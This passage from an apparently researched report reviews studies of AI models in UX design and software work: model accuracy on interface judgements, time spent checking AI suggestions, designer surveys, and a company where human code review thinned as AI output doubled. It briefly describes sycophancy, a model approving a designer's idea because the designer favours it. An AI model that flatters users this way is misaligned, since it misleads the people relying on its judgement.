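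PerceptUI did better. The researchers trained this Qwen model on people's answers and on explanations of why each answer suited the person better than the alternatives. However, its three scores are inconsistent. If they all cover the same pairs, a model that is right 62.1% of the time in one order and 86.4% in the other must be right in both orders for at least 48.5% of pairs. Even at 48.5%, it would get at least one order wrong for about half the pairs.

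The A/B pairs came without information about users, so they don't test whether a model can imitate a particular person. Bougie and colleagues tested that with ratings of website screenshots on a scale from 1 to 9. PerceptUI predicted the exact rating 43.5% of the time when it had the rater's profile and 35.5% with a generic persona. GPT-5.5 without special training was right 29.5% of the time, and always choosing the most common rating would have been right 24.1% of the time. If the burger chain invents a busy father of two, he will be closer to the generic persona than to a real customer's profile. PerceptUI also sees only screenshots, so it can't test whether users get stuck in a payment form, and the researchers recommend it as a supplement to tests with real people.

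Models can also help analyse those tests. Kuang and colleagues used 15 recordings of people thinking aloud while they tried a website, a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. GPT-4 read the transcripts, with screenshots of the product, and listed the problems, their causes and possible fixes. The study used both a plain prompt and one that told GPT-4 to act as an experienced UX evaluator. Twelve professionals analysed the recordings with and without the model's suggestions, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

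Twelve experts then rated the results without knowing whether people, the model or both had produced them. The professionals working with AI suggestions scored higher than people or the model working alone on all seven criteria, such as the accuracy of the problem and the feasibility of the fix. GPT-4 in its expert role matched people at describing problems and proposing fixes. Both versions of the model were worse than people at explaining why a problem had occurred, and one expert thought this was because the model considered only part of the video.

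To compare descriptions of the same problem, Kuang and colleagues used only problems that appeared in all three conditions involving people. This excluded false alarms that the professionals had rejected and problems that people had found only without AI. The experiment therefore shows that AI suggestions help professionals describe fairly evident problems better, but it can't show whether the suggestions help professionals find more problems.

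An earlier study that Kuang and colleagues cite did measure detection. Given transcripts of usability tests, the older GPT-3.5 reached 86% precision and 71% recall, compared with 60.3% and 38% for GPT-4 in the Figma plugin. The studies differ in other ways, but the transcripts are a likely reason for the gap, because people in these tests often say where they are stuck, while a reviewer who has only the screen must predict it. The burger chain may therefore learn more by recording five customers and giving a model the transcripts than by asking it to criticise the screens.

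### Does checking take as long as a fresh audit?

Holst argues that checking AI suggestions takes an expert as long as auditing the site herself, because she has to go through the site in detail to tell good advice from bad. He gives no measurements of checking time.

Nielsen used the ChatGPT-4 test to make a rough estimate of how much time the model would save an expert. Baymard's experts had spent 2 to 10 hours on each screenshot, so he assumed 6 hours for a full analysis, including 3.4 hours on problems within single screens. ChatGPT-4 found 24% of those problems, which would save the expert 0.8 hours. Rejecting its 11 bad suggestions per screenshot would take about an hour, for a net loss of 0.2 hours. On this estimate, checking the model's suggestions is much quicker than a full analysis, but it isn't worthwhile because the model finds so few of the problems.

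Nielsen's reasoning gives a general condition. An AI review saves time if

recall × time for a fresh audit > time to check the suggestions.

With the same times and a recall of 75%, close to what Zhong and colleagues found, the model would save about 2.6 hours for one hour of checking. This assumes that the expert can skip looking for problems the model has already found. An expert who needs a complete list must still examine the whole page for the remaining problems, so the saving may be far smaller. Ordinary audits can also be much shorter than Baymard's. Course slides from TU Graz (2026) allow one to two hours per evaluator for a heuristic evaluation, so an hour of checking could take up most or all of the time saved.

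Holst's argument is therefore strongest when a team wants a complete review and the advice is open-ended. It also applies to predictions about behaviour, such as a claim that fewer delivery options will increase sales. An expert can't tell whether that is true by looking at the page, and may need a user study or an A/B test.

The argument is weaker when a team only wants a few improvements, because the team can stop once it has found some good suggestions. Holst also warns that three to five of every ten suggestions may harm sales, but in Baymard's own test of ChatGPT-4, useless suggestions outnumbered harmful ones by eight to one. Useless changes waste developers' time but don't drive customers away. Designers who tried Duan and colleagues' plugin didn't consider its mistakes dangerous, since a person would read each suggestion first. How well that works depends on the reader, and Nielsen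 expects junior staff to miss several of the bad suggestions.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to narrow questions whose answers are visible in the design. The burger chain could ask the model which screens between the menu and payment don't show the pickup time. If the model names the basket, a designer with little usability training can check that screen in a few seconds. The question is useful only because the team already knows from complaints that customers want to see the time. UX-Ray gets this kind of knowledge from Baymard's research with shoppers.

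Checking only the screens that the model flags will reveal false alarms but not the faults it missed. If the model replies that every screen shows the time, someone still has to check the screens. This takes a minute or two for nine screens, but for a shop with thousands of product pages, a person can check a random sample of the pages that the model passed. If a sample of 30 contains no faults, probably fewer than 10% of all the passed pages are faulty, because at a 10% fault rate a sample of 30 would have no faults only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

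The chain could also ask a model for one open-ended review and treat the result as a list of guesses. An experienced designer can discard the guesses that contradict what the team knows about its customers, and the team can check the rest in the next usability test. When the team asks a model to choose between two versions of a screen, the team should ask again with the order reversed and ignore the answer if the choice changes.

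## Studies of designers and developers at work

Checking a model's output takes time, and people with a deadline may skip it. Most of the tests described so far gave a model a fixed task and graded the result, so they don't show how many faults people would catch in ordinary work. Other researchers have watched designers at work, asked them about their habits or analysed records of software projects. Their findings suggest people check less than they think they should, though none of these studies measured how many faults got through.

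### Designers under observation

In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 16 professional designers as they developed a concept for an immersion blender. Each had an hour to produce a general view, a technical detail and a picture of the blender in someone's hand. They worked on their own laptops with the AI tools they preferred, and all 16 already used AI regularly. Only one specialised in UX, and the product was physical, but the designers had to keep several pictures consistent, as app designers do with screens.

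In Cavallin and Spagnol's study, all but one of the designers consulted ChatGPT to start off or to check a decision, typically in exchanges of 20 to 40 seconds. They had more trouble generating images. Some repeatedly rewrote a prompt to get the image they wanted, which the researchers call a communication loop. Three design professors rated the concepts from 1 to 5. The two designers with the most loops scored 2.9 and 3.0, while the four without any scored 3.2, 3.6, 4.1 and 5.0. The researchers conclude that loops are a main obstacle to good results. However, three of the four designers without loops used AI mainly for advice, so they had little opportunity to get into one. One of the two with the most loops used a free image generator, which could explain both the loops and the low score.

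The researchers give examples of how the designers used the outputs, but didn't count how many they kept or discarded. One designer kept a picture from Adobe Firefly and repaired the hands in Photoshop. Another dropped some details because the free tool couldn't reproduce the same object in different views. A third stayed with Midjourney and adjusted the colour and style a little with each prompt. The highest-rated designer combined ChatGPT and two image tools with Photoshop. Fourteen of the 16 designers spent little or no time on final refinement, probably in part because they had only an hour.

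Some of the designers also relied on ChatGPT for facts they couldn't easily check. One said, "I don't question the information that actually arrives." That designer's concept scored 4.7, the second-highest rating, but the professors judged pictures, which wouldn't reveal a factual error about a motor. When another designer felt they lacked the background to judge whether ideas were physically feasible, they asked ChatGPT.

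Cavallin and Spagnol also report a trade-off. The ten designers who used AI for both pictures and advice scored 1.1 points higher for looks than the five who used it mainly for advice, but 0.7 points lower for meeting the requirements. The 0.7-point gap doesn't fit the individual scores. Thirteen of the 16 designers received full marks for meeting the requirements, and the other scores allow a gap of at most 0.2 between the groups. The study therefore gives some evidence that generated pictures look better, but hardly any that they meet the requirements less well.

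Li, Maheshwari and Voelker (2025), in *User-Centered Design with AI in the Loop*, describe their three-person team's work on an interface for highway engineers to search past traffic data, in which every event has 27 attributes. The team sketched on paper and drew screens in Figma, then tried vibe coding with v0 and a similar tool, Bolt.new. In the generated pages, the team noticed features they had overlooked, such as a button to clear all the fields. They had also planned a fixed filter for each attribute, but one generated page had a better design that let engineers build their own filters from a field, an operator and a value.

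The code caused more trouble than the ideas. Errors accumulated when the team asked for one change after another in the same chat. Starting a new chat didn't solve the problem, because the resulting designs were hard to combine. When the team uploaded screenshots of its Figma screens, the tools reproduced their appearance accurately but not the interactions. Some errors took long conversations to fix, which distracted the team from the design. The team used free versions of 2025 tools, but coding agents in later benchmarks also lost features over several rounds of changes.

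The prototypes improved the engineers' feedback. The engineers held back detailed criticism of rough sketches because they regarded them as preliminary. Once they could click through a page, they found problems and suggested features. In this project, the polish helped people outside the team criticise the design, though Nielsen warned that a polished prototype can make a team too attached to its design. Li and colleagues didn't measure the time saved or count the comments. The same people used both methods, after three months of studying the data, so the case can't show how vibe coding would work for a team that knew less.

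*Incorporating AI into the UX Design Process* (Mohammadi Mohammadi and Ruud, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, covers the start of a project. In two workshops, junior and mid-level designers thought aloud while using AI tools for ideation, then wrote love letters or break-up letters to the AI. They valued it mainly as a warm-up that gave them first directions. Their complaints included generic ideas and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic model would be a poor judge of whether a design is feasible, since it might approve an idea just because the designer favors it.

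The thesis makes six recommendations. For example, designers should ask AI for varied, rough ideas and then continue alone, and they should use it to challenge their ideas rather than to get advice. The participants discussed the recommendations in a focus group, but nobody tested whether following them led to better concepts. The advice to have a model challenge ideas fits the brainstorming experiments, in which questions helped more than suggestions.

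### What designers report in surveys

Designlab's *AI in UX & Product Design 2026 Survey Report* (2026) surveyed just over 200 designers in late 2025. Designlab recruited them from its own community and sells AI training, so they are probably more interested in AI than most designers. Even so, 54% said AI was involved in less than a quarter of their design hours, and only about 10% said more than half. Using the midpoint of the range each designer chose, the average is about 27% of design hours.

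Writing was the most common use. About two thirds of the designers often or always used AI for button labels and other interface text. Designlab reports that 57.3% used it for prototypes and wireframes, compared with about 20% a year earlier, but the newer figure includes people who did so "occasionally", and only 25.4% did so often or always. Designlab also found lower use for accessibility and testing, where faults often don't show on the screen.

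Figures for trust vary widely, largely because the surveys asked different questions. ADPList reports the result from Figma's 2025 survey. UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) asked 1,478 designers and builders how far they trusted AI output in their work. UX Tools recruited them through its newsletter, social media and sponsors.

| Survey | What designers said about trust |
|---|---|
| Figma, 2025 | 32% trust AI output |
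| Designlab, late 2025 | 17% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of trust, and 49% chose 3 |
| UX Tools, March and April 2026 | 63% use the output only for exploration or as drafts that they edit heavily |
| | 33% would ship it after a review or minor changes |
| | 1.4% trust it fully, without oversight |

The UX Tools survey is the most useful because it covers what people do with the output. Most respondents said they select from it and edit it, and hardly anyone claimed to use it unchecked. However, 44% said they spent about half or more of their building time on vibe coding, which the survey defined as generating code "you may not fully understand". People can try out code they don't understand, but they would find it hard to check for security and accessibility faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

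Designers are also more confident that AI saves time than that it improves the work. In Figma's survey, 78% of respondents said AI made their work more efficient and 58% said it improved quality, according to TechRadar's *Figma's latest survey shows AI is not yet living up to its over-hyped promise*. ADPList breaks the quality figure down into 68% for developers and 40% for designers. It explains the gap by saying that developers can run tests on code, whereas judgements of design are more subjective. Quality remained a common complaint when the investment firm Designer Fund (2026) surveyed designers, who named unreliable output as their most frequent difficulty with AI.

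Surveys give a less clear picture of how long correction takes. Nielsen reports on a survey by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi, who questioned 217 designers in 43 countries in February and March 2026. Of these designers, 71% said they spent significantly more time evaluating and filtering AI output than making original work, as did 91% of advanced users. This is hard to reconcile with Designlab's finding that AI was involved in less than a quarter of most designers' hours, unless original work takes up even less of their time. The surveys reached different people, and a designer might count editing a generated screen as either evaluation or original work. Neither survey timed anyone, so how many hours designers spend on correction remains unknown.

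### The expertise that checking requires

For *The Influence of Generative AI on Early UX Work*, Enthed and Lorek (2025) interviewed UX staff and managers at Volvo Group, the truck maker, along with outside experts. Many of the Volvo staff insisted that people must check what the models produce, but some of them admitted that they often didn't. One said, "I currently don't fact-check too much of what I get", and added that an error could cause serious problems if it went further. Another blamed laziness. A third thought people faced with a lot of data might be inclined to trust an AI summary straight away.

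The outside experts said that the more a company uses AI, the more it needs people who can recognise confidently worded mistakes. But designers learn this skill partly by doing routine work, which companies hand to AI first. One expert compared this with flying, where a good autopilot leaves pilots with little practice for when it fails. Another said that companies had begun to hire fewer juniors for routine work, so fewer people would become experts. The experts also thought that beginners, who need the most help, benefit least from AI because they can't tell good answers from bad ones.

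This is mostly a prediction, and the Volvo staff rarely raised it themselves. One manager had noticed that they had become worse at putting things into words since using AI for writing. In Designlab's survey, about 76% of designers said that AI had not led to widespread cuts in team size or dramatic changes in roles. That doesn't rule out fewer openings for juniors, because a team can stay the same size while it stops hiring beginners.

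Evidence on whether experienced people gain more from AI is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one company, gains in the number of code submissions were similar from ordinary engineers to senior ones. Neither result shows whether people lose skills, but He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is still concentrated among experienced developers, and that long reliance on AI can weaken it.

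A model may also have less information about a project in practice than in a test. In the interviews, Volvo staff said they avoided giving ChatGPT sensitive information, and one wasn't sure whether even a product name was allowed. The design agents in benchmarks had the full brief and the brand's components. An employee who leaves out such details for fear of a leak will get more generic output and have more to correct.

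### A company that doubled its code submissions

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. The head of technology and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

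The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. There were 3.1 times as many requests in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

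| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automatic tool | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before. But the number that no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

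Merge requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. By the end, about 90% of all requests carried the label, so the shortage of reviewers affected nearly all the code.

The records don't show how carefully anyone read. A reviewer may study a change for an hour and approve it without comment, or write "nice" after a glance. Still, the median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers read many more changes carefully without finding more to comment on, particularly as the changes were longer.

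### What a low revert rate leaves out

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which means restoring the earlier code. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as output doubled. A manager might conclude that reviewers were still catching the faults. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and then decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

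revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone notices × share of noticed faults that the team undoes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a fault, people notice 40% of the faults, and the team reverts half of those. That makes 20 reverts, a revert rate of 2%, and leaves 60 faults unnoticed. If the number of faults doubles to 200 but people notice only 20% of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but 160 faults go unnoticed.

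The accessibility and access-control faults found in audits of AI-built apps would seldom lead to a revert, because the app still works for the people who maintain it. The revert rate better detects changes that break the checkout for everyone, because people notice such changes within minutes.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of declining quality. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change. But among developers who had adopted AI, the number of bug fixes had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out a slower decline. The company's automatic reviewers might also have helped keep quality up, but the study didn't measure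 how many faults they caught.

### Why releases grew less than code

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the increase for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

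| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

The number of lines of code rose about 17-fold. Demirer and colleagues explain the much smaller rise in releases by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.25. For a single stage of the work, this gives

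output = (a·x⁻³ + (1 − a)·h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of material from the previous stage, h is human effort and a is the weight of the material. Suppose x and h both start at 1 and the weight is one half. Doubling the material then raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by no more than 26%. If human effort doubles as well, output doubles.

The gap between commits and releases doesn't show how much time people spend on correction. The figures work out to roughly twice as many commits per release, but those commits could be repairs, extra features or abandoned experiments. A team may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to code, such as waiting for a payment provider's approval.

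Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though the size of the increase varies widely. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may not have found them yet. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

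### Reported and recorded checks

Only 1.4% of respondents to the UX Tools survey trust AI output without oversight, but 32% of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study had no human reviewer. These figures are compatible because the survey asked mostly designers about their own habits, while the company's records cover review by a colleague. A developer may have read and tested every line before submitting it. But developers easily miss their own mistakes, and one who had an agent write the code may know it little better than a reviewer does.

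Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The rate was lowest, at less than 30%, for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

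The Volvo interviews come closest to directly comparing what people say with what they do, because some staff who called for checking admitted to skipping it. This fits the earlier experiments, in which most people in a sample from the car-parts study accepted GPT-4.1's rewriting unchanged, and the developers using GitHub Copilot never asked it about accessibility. In both experiments, people were working on an experimenter's task and had little to lose from a fault. Nobody seems to have recorded designers checking AI-made screens for a product they were about to ship.

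People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. MIT Sloan reports that developers say they can now do in minutes what used to take a day. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, summarised by Dubach, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about designers' estimates of how long they spend on correction.

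### Review practices with evidence behind them

None of these field studies compared different ways of reviewing. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody has read. Their data show why such rules are needed, but the company they studied didn't try them.

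A simple calculation can at least show when a team has too few reviewers:

hours of review needed = number of changes × hours for one careful review.

Suppose the burger chain's developers submit 40 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review carefully, or 20 hours in total. If an agent doubles the number of changes, careful review takes 40 hours. If reviewers still have only 20, they must either halve the time they spend on each change or leave half of the changes unread. The team should decide which changes to leave unreviewed before the queue builds up. Changes to payments, log-in and customer records should always get a human review, while a new photo on the menu page can probably go without one.

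The best evidence for particular practices comes from the earlier tests of web apps and the security audits. They support checking a running app against the full list of requirements after every change, using AI tools to flag possible faults and people to confirm them.

The observational studies offer weaker evidence for two more habits. One is showing users something they can click instead of a sketch, which drew more detailed criticism in the traffic project. The other is repairing a picture or screen by hand, or changing tools, after several prompts have failed to fix it, which may be quicker than prompting again. Several of the best-rated blender designers combined tools in this way, though they may simply have been better designers.

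The burger chain can also test its reviewers by planting ten known faults in a trial copy of the app, such as a total that ignores the portion size and a receipt that opens for the wrong customer, and counting how many they find in their usual review. With only ten faults, the count gives a rough estimate of the share that reviewers notice, which the revert rate can't measure. If junior designers search for the faults before they see an AI tool's list, they also get some of the practice that the experts in the Volvo study feared juniors would lose.
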